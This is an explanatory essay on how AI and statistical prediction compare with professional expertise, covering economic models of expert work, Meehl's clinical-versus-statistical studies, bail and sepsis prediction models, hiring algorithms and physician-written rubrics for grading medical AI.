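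To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on anybody's opinion of a job. A task counts as more expert if its description uses uncommon words that belong to a particular field, such as engineering or plumbing. Across 303 occupations, pay rose and employment fell where the remaining work became more expert by this measure. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets set them apart until navigation apps took over that part of the job.

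This is better evidence than a model alone, but the data end in 2018, before the current kind of AI, and clerks need no licence. Even with software that diagnoses perfectly, a nurse may diagnose only if the law lets her. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employers may instead have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one became so productive.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applied the idea to AI. Diagnosis is one of a doctor's expert tasks, so if AI takes it over, doctors' pay may fall while nurse practitioners and physician assistants take on work that used to be closed to them. In software, AI that writes routine code relieves senior engineers of that work but takes away the main thing juniors had to offer. Whether AI helps programmers therefore depends on how senior they are. A separate problem is where future senior engineers would learn their trade.

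### Autor's case for sharing out expert work

Autor sees the first of these changes as an opportunity. His precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900. Autor thinks AI could let nurse practitioners and many other workers take on harder decisions, and so lower the price of medical care, legal help and education.

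He does not think AI can do this for people with no training. He imagines replacing his old fuse box by following a YouTube video, and discovering halfway through that it is not quite like the one on the screen. An electrician could use the same video safely. He describes his thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

Nurse practitioners are good evidence that people other than doctors can do part of a doctor's work and earn well from it, but weaker evidence for what AI would do. Nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s to relieve a shortage of family doctors. They had to set up courses and certification, and win changes in the law despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Better electronic records helped, but nurses still needed a licence to prescribe.

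Autor's hope also rests on AI whose main role is to advise. In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can get more output from AI that does the work itself, so they would choose advisory AI only if they had to. Wider access can also bring more jobs at lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks, whose jobs nearly tripled in number. That might still benefit patients who cannot get an appointment. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a worse possibility, in which human expertise loses all its scarcity value and most income goes to the machines' owners.

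### Experts who are good at different things

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) gives problems two dimensions, with AI stronger in one and humans in the other. A single scale of knowledge does not fit doctors and AI, because it implies that whoever ranks higher can solve everything that those below can solve.

Suppose that out of 100 cases, a doctor and an AI can both solve 10, only the AI can solve another 30, only the doctor can solve another 20, and neither can solve the remaining 40. The AI tries first and passes 60 cases to the doctor, who solves 20 of them, or a third. Without the AI, she would solve 30 percent of the cases she saw. So her time is worth slightly more when the AI goes first, even though it takes 10 cases she could have solved.

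If the AI now improves at the things she was better at, it might take over 8 of the 20 cases that only she could solve and 24 of the 40 that nobody could. She would then solve 12 of the 28 cases that still reach her, or 43 percent. Fewer patients would need her, but an hour of her time would do more good, and in the model her pay would go up. If the AI instead took over 12 of her cases and 16 of the unsolved ones, she would solve only 8 of the remaining 32 and would do better on her own. Her pay would always fall if she and the AI could combine their partial knowledge perfectly on every case, because the AI's progress would then only take away cases that she was helping to solve.

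Researchers often measure what people contribute by the gap in performance between AI alone and AI plus a person. In the favourable version of this example, that gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 while the doctor's time becomes more valuable. Ide and Talamàs mention an experiment by Merali where more than five hundred professionals each worked with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better alone, but people using them improved comparatively little. The narrowing gap does not by itself mean that the professionals were becoming less useful.

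Teams raise a similar difficulty. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a small economy in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Its formula for competence penalises weak skills, so each specialist working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team has 5. An AI scoring 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any specialist but less competent than the team. The economy also has two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but help the others work together. Adding them raises total output from 165 to 182. A manager who ranked these workers individually, as the hospital manager ranks surgeons, would put the coordinators last.

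### What the models assume away

Ide and Talamàs count a problem as either solved or unsolved. The other models measure output and pay, and also assume that what counts as good work is already settled. None of them accounts for a tenant who must choose between £4,000 and an admission that her landlord was wrong. Her choice depends on what she values, so a lawyer should not treat it as a very hard problem to pass up to someone with a knowledge level of 0.95.

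Measurement is a deeper problem for anybody who wants to use the models to decide who should judge experts. Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone's knowledge is perfectly observable. The surgeons and their manager are arguing about exactly that. In the model nobody needs meta-expertise, since employers can already see how good everybody is. (Fuchs and colleagues studied the human hierarchy without this assumption in 2015.)

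The hierarchy also works only if workers notice when they have failed. Margondai and colleagues report that language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, although the studies they cite mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier. In the earlier example of an AI at 0.8 under an expert at 0.9, if the AI misses half of its failures, 85 out of 100 clients get a correct answer instead of 90, and ten get a wrong one that nobody has questioned. The economic model treats a failure as producing nothing, but a wrong answer, such as a wrong dose, can be much worse than none.

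If the expert checked every case, and each check took her as long as answering a question, she could serve four AI workers instead of twenty. With her help they would solve 3.6 and cost 3.2, leaving her 0.4, less than half of what she earns alone. So the case for putting AI under an expert depends heavily on how quickly she can find its mistakes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that checking an AI's output may take different knowledge from doing the work, so the person best at the hard cases may not be the best checker.

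AI might also reduce the helper's work. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that reduces the effort managers spend coordinating each worker. In the worked example, reducing the effort per question from 0.25 to 0.1 would let one helper serve 25 juniors instead of 10. Farach, who works at Microsoft, finds that this number stays limited only if consequential decisions still require some minimum effort. For a doctor, that minimum might be the time it takes to read a case before signing it. If a clinic lets her sign without reading, there is no limit to how many cases she can nominally supervise.

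Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms, at a price held down by competition. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, allow for more concentration. In their model, once AI agents coordinate well enough, a larger AI firm is always more productive than a smaller one, and a single giant firm can take over a large market. That firm still only breaks even, because rivals could enter if it charged more. They judge that today's agents still coordinate poorly, and stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

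A real supplier might face no such rival. The expert with twenty AI workers earns 2.0 when each costs 0.8. If the price rose by just under 7 percent, to 0.855, she would earn 0.9, the same as working alone, and the supplier would have taken her whole gain. That assumes the firm has no juniors left. If it had kept them, she could go back to helping them once the price passed about 0.81.

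## Statistical rules compared with expert judgment

The economists' models assume that somebody can tell how good each expert is. Psychologists were already trying to measure this before the Second World War. They had professionals and a simple formula predict the same thing, such as students' grades, and checked which forecasts came closer. The formula usually did at least as well. These studies tested far simpler tools than current AI, but they produced the first evidence for the claim that outsiders can beat professionals.

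### Meehl and the clinicians

A psychologist named Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors at the university, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form from the student and a colleague's notes, and they also interviewed the student. The counsellors' forecasts correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 in one group of students and 0.69 in another, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70, where 0 means useless forecasts and 1 means perfect ones. The differences were small enough to be chance, so Sarbin measured no benefit from the interview and the extra tests.

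Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* collected studies that compared the two methods. He called a prediction clinical if a person weighed the information in her head, and statistical if a formula did. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he judged their relevance, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so. Meehl was a clinical psychologist himself, so the best-known attack on clinicians' forecasts came from within their profession.

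He acknowledged limits to the result. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of one of three outcomes: success in training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness. He often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested an equation on the same people they had used to build it, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is.

In a study of 1,000 Illinois parole cases, Burgess's formula predicted failure on parole more accurately than two prison psychiatrists did, but predicted success less accurately. The formula counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner, such as his crime and age, favoured success. Its predictions of success were right 76 percent of the time, against 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 69 percent of the time, against 30 and 51 percent. The psychiatrists could also leave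 out cases they found doubtful, which the formula could not. Meehl thought it safe to favour the formula, but a parole board's view of these results would depend on whether it cared more about avoiding the release of prisoners who would fail or the detention of those who would succeed.

Nearly half a century later, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5 percent, so the two did about equally well in roughly half.

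In about half of the studies, a patient or student would have had an equally good forecast from a formula or an expert, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. Meehl thought a tie still counted against the clinicians, because they cost more. In 1986 he wrote that charging people ten times as much for a less accurate forecast "is not a sound ethical practice", even if it felt warmer to the forecaster. He suspected that his colleagues resisted the evidence partly because they feared for their jobs and partly because forecasting was part of their self-image.

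### Why a simple rule is hard to beat

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but a person often doesn't. Suppose a counsellor predicts her students' grades and weighs every fact about them correctly. If she were perfectly consistent, her forecasts would correlate with the grades at 0.50. If her mood and tiredness add random variation as large as the real differences she detects between students, the correlation falls to 0.50/√2, or about 0.35. Inconsistency alone reduces the correlation by almost a third.

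People also give facts the wrong weight. A counsellor may remember a confident interview better than a more informative high-school rank. But the formula's weights do not have to be very good. Burgess gave all 21 of his facts equal weight, and eight of the fifteen multi-factor studies in Meehl's review used weights chosen by judgment or another rough method. Much of a rule's advantage therefore seems to come from applying the weights consistently.

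Using more variables does not guarantee more accurate predictions. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, yet it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

In one study in Meehl's book, a formula relied on skilled readers of case files to notice facts, but combined those facts into better forecasts than the readers made. The readers rated fairly complex features of clients' first interviews, and the crude formula added up the ratings. Its totals correlated at 0.52 with the progress of 47 clients whom the researchers had not used to build it. When the readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

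Giving professionals a formula's answer and letting them adjust it may not improve on the formula. Melton tried something similar with fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, who predicted the grades of 543 first-year students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not reliably better. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast tended to make it worse by adjusting it, though the evidence for this was borderline. Having the forecast did help poor forecasters, who became as accurate as the good ones.

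Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overriding a statistical rule. In his example, a sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90 percent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have included them in the equation, but this one is clearly reason enough to disregard its prediction.

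But many weaker reasons can seem as decisive as a broken leg. Suppose the equation predicts a visit on each of 100 Fridays and is right on 90, and a broken leg explains one of the ten misses. A friend who overrides the equation only for the leg gets 91 right. If she also overrides it on ten other Fridays because of rain or a bad review, and neither actually keeps the professor at home, she will spoil about nine correct forecasts and rescue one, leaving her with about 83 right.

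Whether an expert can learn to tell the difference depends on her work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conclusion that expert intuition is reliable when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. It also interprets Meehl's and Grove's results as evidence against unstructured judgment, and infers that experts should turn their reasoning into explicit procedures. This inference fits the case-file study, in which the readers' knowledge became useful once they divided it into ratings.

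### The Supreme Court forecasting contest

Predicting court decisions seems harder for a formula than predicting college grades, because lawyers argue about the details of each case. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Two of the four researchers were political scientists and two were law professors.

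The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party responding, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The researchers fitted the model's decision trees, which work through a short series of questions, to all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. For Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, one branch was roughly this: if the lower court's ruling was liberal, predict that she will vote to reverse it, and otherwise go to the next question.

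The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They predicted cases in their own specialties, could read whatever they liked, and did not discuss their forecasts with others assigned to the same case.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Case outcomes correct** | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| **Individual justices' votes correct** | 66.7% | 67.9% |

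The experts could predict votes slightly better and outcomes much worse because some votes matter more than others. They did best with the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst with O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote.

The model's lead is less secure than it appears from the percentages. Martin and colleagues also counted the majority view of the two or three experts on each case. The majority was right in 40 of the 68 cases and wrong in 21, and in seven the experts were split. If an extra expert had broken the ties at the usual success rate, the group would have reached about 65 percent, and the gap from the model would no longer have been statistically significant. The Court also reverses well over half of the rulings it agrees to review, so predicting "reverse" every time would have been a useful baseline for comparison. The contest covered only one term. According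 to WashU's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, the organisers did not repeat the expert panel the next year, mostly because of the cost and complexity.

The experts did much better than the model in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure. The question in *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* was whether a statute's wording stopped a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would uphold the lower court 9–0, while the model, which had no variable for a statute's wording, predicted a 5–4 reversal. Two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one about the law school and the other about undergraduates, had the same values on the model's variables, so it wrongly predicted that O'Connor would vote the same way in both. Software that can read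 the briefs is not limited to such variables.

McAfee and Brynjolfsson use this contest as evidence for trusting data over experienced people. Pasquale replies that the data and the algorithms come from experienced people in the first place. He is right, since the model learned from 628 decisions by justices, but the source of the data doesn't settle who forecasts better. A stronger reply is that predicting a court's decisions is a different job from making them. The model predicted whether O'Connor would vote to reverse, not whether she should, and it didn't predict the legal principle the Court would announce, which lawyers need in later cases. Pauline Kim, one of the law professors who ran the contest, made the same point, saying that there is much more to the law than affirming or reversing.

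### Kleinberg and colleagues on bail

Bail is a better case for the formula because an American judge's decision to jail someone before trial or send them home depends largely on predicting what the person would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to make that prediction and simulated what would happen if it replaced the judges' own. The five researchers were computer scientists and economists, the two groups whose claims over other professions Pasquale criticises.

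In one simulation, the software could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the researchers found that the software could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

These are very large gains for a change that needs no new police or prisons, but they are simulated, and "up to" marks the best case. Later work makes it plausible that some judges predict badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. This estimate doesn't show that the other judges would do worse than software.

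### The defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

The hardest part of such a comparison is that the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and jails 30, and police later rearrest 14 of the 70. Nobody can know what the other 30 would have done if released, so researchers can directly test a model's predictions only on the 70. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

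Now suppose a model would also release 70 people, 60 whom the judge released and ten whom she jailed. It would jail the other ten she released, six of whom police rearrested. The 60 people whom both would release account for the judge's other eight rearrests. The data cannot show how many of the ten people she jailed would have been rearrested if released. If none would have been, the model's total is eight, compared with the judge's 14. If all ten would have been, its total is 18. The model does better than the judge only if fewer than six of the ten would have been rearrested.

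*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company that D'Amour advised. He could easily check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had approved those loans and the borrowers had either repaid or not. He couldn't check it where it was more lenient, because the officers had made no loan.

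Researchers could fill the gap by assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails if the judge saw something missing from the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this possibility as a central difficulty. For example, the judge may have heard a defendant threaten a witness in the corridor. He is a broken-leg case, but the model would release him because his record looks like the others'.

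A partial solution uses differences in leniency between judges. In the data that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Researchers can have the model pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70 without guessing how anyone would have behaved, because all of these people were actually released.

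This is a fair test of whether a model can choose whom else to jail, but not of whether it could safely release someone whom even the lenient judge held. Jailing 41.9 percent fewer people means releasing many whom judges had jailed, so the largest projected gains depend most on people for whom the evidence is indirect.

In medicine, missing outcomes can make a wrong forecast look right. If doctors expect that a patient will not recover after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the forecast was correct. A model trained on records of such deaths could learn the doctors' pessimism as if it were a fact about the disease. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores its model using experts' judgments of what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe, so the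 evaluation had to rely on the kind of expert the model might replace.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Even for released defendants, researchers see only arrests, not crimes, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant. An offence that nobody reports is missing from the data, and a wrongful arrest counts against a person who did nothing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a proxy such as arrests stands in for the outcome people care about, giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting that outcome.

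Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and for a fifth in another, and a man from each has two past arrests. The first man has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. Ten is an extreme number and may partly reflect bad luck, so suppose the best forecasts for next year are four offences for the first man and six for the second. The expected number of arrests is then two for the first man and 1.2 for the second. A model that predicts arrests using neighbourhood as an input will correctly rate the first man as more likely to be arrested. A judge who treats that score as the risk of crime, and jails the man with the higher score, will jail the one expected to commit fewer offences.

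Leaving the neighbourhood out would improve the forecast of crime in this case, even though it would worsen the forecast of arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that including a fact worsens the forecast of the true outcome if, after accounting for the model's other information, that fact predicts a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. If arrests differed from crimes only by random error, more information would still help.

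The condition is hard to check. The paper's test used real rearrests from 25,918 felony cases in a large American county, but it had to simulate the crimes because no record of actual offending exists. Whether to include a neighbourhood therefore depends on beliefs about how police work there, and somebody who knows the local police may judge this better than somebody who knows only the data. Health care has the same problem when software predicts medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, because a patient who cannot get an appointment costs little but may be very ill.

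### Goals, facts and reactions

With a good outcome measure and complete records, these comparisons can show who better predicts a recorded outcome. This is useful evidence, and professionals have often been wrong to dismiss it. But the prediction is only part of the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues' software could be used to reduce crime or the number of people in jail, or some of each, but a forecast can't determine how many people a city should jail to prevent one robbery. The researchers acknowledge that judges may care about things other than the outcome the software predicts, such as violent crime or racial inequity. They were able to check those two because both appear in the data, but the data may not record other harms, such as a mother losing her job while she waits in jail for trial.

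Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also hurt different people. D'Amour points out that a bad loan hurts the lender, who can see the loss in the accounts, while a wrongly refused loan hurts the applicant and leaves no record. Similarly, a judge who grants bail to a man who then robs somebody may hear about it, but if she jails a man who would have caused no trouble, nobody will find out. Judges therefore get poor feedback to learn from, and anyone who builds software from their records lacks the same information.

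The comparisons also start after someone has gathered the facts. This hardly matters for college grades, because a clerk can look up a rank and a test score. In the case-file study, however, skilled readers had to produce the numbers. Pasquale argues that collecting and cleaning data well takes professional judgment, and the study supports him, at least for interviews.

Finally, a forecast can change what people do for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with judges feeling safer releasing people when they could cite the algorithm if something went wrong. A comparison based on old records cannot detect this effect because those judges had no algorithm to cite.

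In a trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which a judge received a pretrial risk score. The scores did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that decisions made without the judge, either by the risk score alone or by a language model, would have been worse. This does not refute the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used a different algorithm in a different place. But a city that bought a risk score because of that simulation could have seen no improvement.

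## Building professional AI with and without domain experts

The software in the bail simulation learned from records that police, clerks and judges had made in their work. Even if Pasquale is right that gathering such data takes professional judgment, developers may not need a profession's help to use its old records, and some have tried to work without that help. Researchers have observed a few of these developers at work, and hospitals have tested what others produced.

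### Where expert judgment enters

Doctors helped with nearly every stage of building ChatGPT for Clinicians, an assistant that OpenAI launched in April 2026. Optometry Times (2026) reports that it is free to verified American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists.

Someone first has to choose the task. OpenAI tests the assistant on three kinds of work that clinicians were already using ChatGPT for: questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

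The next step is labelling, or attaching a correct answer to each example. A radiologist can label a scan "malignant", but medical advice rarely has one right answer. So OpenAI has physicians review sample responses and point out where one misses important context or sounds too confident. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and one reviews another every few minutes.

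Their comments become rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. Suppose the woman on lisinopril asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. A rubric might give five points for warning that the combination can harm her kidneys, three for suggesting another painkiller, and four for telling her to arrange a kidney test. An answer with the warning and the other painkiller scores 8 out of 12, and one with the warning and the test scores 9. If the test is worth only two points, the first answer scores higher, 8 to 7. So even if doctors wrote every criterion, whoever set the points would still decide which answer was better.

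A developer can also train a model on this kind of feedback. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A mistake in the rubric then changes both the scores and the advice patients get.

Testing and release come last. ChatAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that doctors tested nearly 7,000 conversations before the launch and rated 99.6 percent of the outputs safe and accurate. If each conversation was counted once, about 28 fell short. Doctors rated the outputs, but OpenAI decided that 99.6 percent was good enough for release. A hospital might accept that rate for drafting letters but not for calculating doses.

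### A hiring system meant to replace recruiters' judgment

van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, describe seven months inside a European multinational that had more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 trainee posts. The company wanted to keep managers' biases out of hiring, and bought software from a vendor that promised objective evaluations. More than 350 candidates and 40 top-performing employees played computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness. The algorithm then gave each new applicant a percentage match with the top performers.

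The pilot found a bias that the recruiters had missed. Assessors tended to choose extraverts, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. But the company had picked its 40 top performers by their appraisal scores, which usually come from managers. The software was therefore probably trained on the judgment of the same people it was supposed to correct. There was also no way to know how rejected applicants would have done in the job, just as there is no way to know how defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released.

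The human-resources team kept a person involved at every step and ignored the software's scores for video interviews, which it considered unreliable. The team began with a fixed cut-off for the match score but later departed from it. Managers overruled the software's assessments, some applicants gamed the system, and the data scientists blamed the users.

The same researchers saw a more direct attempt to exclude experts during two years of fieldwork on how developers built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers set out to exclude the hiring specialists, but alternated between leaving out the specialists' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning. Working on the system also made both the developers and the specialists examine how they reached their own conclusions.

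It might still be possible to build a hiring system without recruiters. A company hiring salespeople could train the system on sales figures and might need much less advice from recruiters. But it would still have to decide whether someone who sold a lot but drove away three colleagues was a successful hire.

### What hospital managers found behind the labels

Companies that sell diagnostic software usually report its "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

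Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers in an American hospital's radiology department for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools. The managers were medically trained and most still read scans, so they could judge the tools as domain experts. The advertised figures impressed them. One tool, which estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, scored 0.989 for matching experts to within twelve months. Yet all five tools disappointed when the hospital tried them on its own cases, and one manager complained that the outline of a brain tumour took "half the scalp with it".

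The managers looked for an explanation in the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as correct answers. They had already checked who made the labels, so they now examined how they were made. In the developers' study of a mammogram tool, radiologists had read each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the software would have the same information. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice to skip the earlier images. The study therefore compared the software with radiologists who lacked information they would normally use.

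Then the managers began to doubt their own labels too. They had tested the tools against the opinions of one or two of the hospital's radiologists, who turned out to outline tumours quite differently. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said. The pilots are therefore weaker evidence against the tools than they seem, because either the software or the radiologist could have been wrong when they disagreed.

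Suppose a radiologist is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no scans. Software that copied her exactly would agree with her on all 100 and be right about 90. Software that was always right would agree with her on only 90, so it would look worse. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that comparisons of AI with people typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers. This can hide the fact that an AI is better than the experts, or just as easily make a worse AI look good.

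The managers went ahead with three tools anyway. They thought their own methods for measuring tumours and bone age were poor enough for a flawed tool to help. The third tool only moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, so a false alarm would do little harm. Before testing it, they changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which affected how many patients it would move up. The two breast-cancer tools stalled, although biopsies and long-term records could have given a better answer than any radiologist's opinion. Those records are expensive, and missed cancers can take a year or more to appear.

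### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software most American hospitals use, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those (12 percent) involved a patient with sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught. An alert might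 have helped those 183, or about one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. It also used antibiotics as an input. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to measure how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions.

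| Which of the model's scores count | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient leaves | 0.87 |
| Only scores before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores before that point and before doctors order tests or treatment for it | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Thinner records early in a stay may explain part of the fall, but most likely the model appeared accurate when it repeated what doctors already suspected. Whatever advice Epic took from doctors, other doctors' judgment entered the model through bills and drug orders, and did more harm than good there. Singh and Epic had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Only one of the definitions suited a doctor who wanted a warning before she had recognized sepsis herself.

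In 2022 Epic released a revised model that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and still 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The improvement is large, so the first model failed partly because of bad design. Still, with the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

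The way researchers summarise the scores also affects how well a model appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A nurse checking a patient's current score doesn't know whether it will be the highest.

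Even the better test relied on doctors to say who was ill. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case nobody suspected would count as healthy. The time of onset is disputable too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who were shown descriptions of real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset time that many models use as a label.

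### Doctors' rubrics and AI graders

OpenAI deliberately sought doctors' judgment, which sepsis software had absorbed by accident. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to build HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that it released in 2025. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The model GPT-4.1 does the marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with one another, and that answers from OpenAI's best models scored higher than doctors' own answers.

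*HealthBench Professional*, the 2026 successor, uses conversations written by physicians, and at least three physicians work on each rubric. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored the physicians' answers on this test too. This is a strong result for the outsiders, because an AI company's system beat doctors on criteria doctors had written. The test covers only written answers, and a doctor typing a reply may lose points for omitting something a colleague would take for granted.

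GPT-5.4 also scored higher inside the clinicians' product than on its own, so adapting AI to medicine was still useful even with a very capable general model. But the firm that adapted the model also owned it, and it reported beating other companies' models as well. A small medical software company would find that hard to match.

AI graders no longer have to come from OpenAI either. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on 29,511 of the physicians' judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Gemma's agreement with the physicians was 0.698, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.672 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

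A grader can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows no more medicine than they do. Suppose four in five doctors would say that an answer meets some criterion. Two doctors picked at random agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a grader that always gives the majority view agrees with a random doctor 80 percent of the time. Such a grader is a better guide to what doctors usually think than a single doctor is, but it is wrong whenever the minority is right.

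Scores can also change with the grader. When Gemma graded instead of GPT-4.1, another model's score rose by 6.9 points on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points on its hardest cases. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The comparison of AI grading with physicians' grading had covered only general criteria that doctors had agreed on, so the evidence that AI can grade as well as a doctor is stronger for those criteria than for the details of one patient's case.

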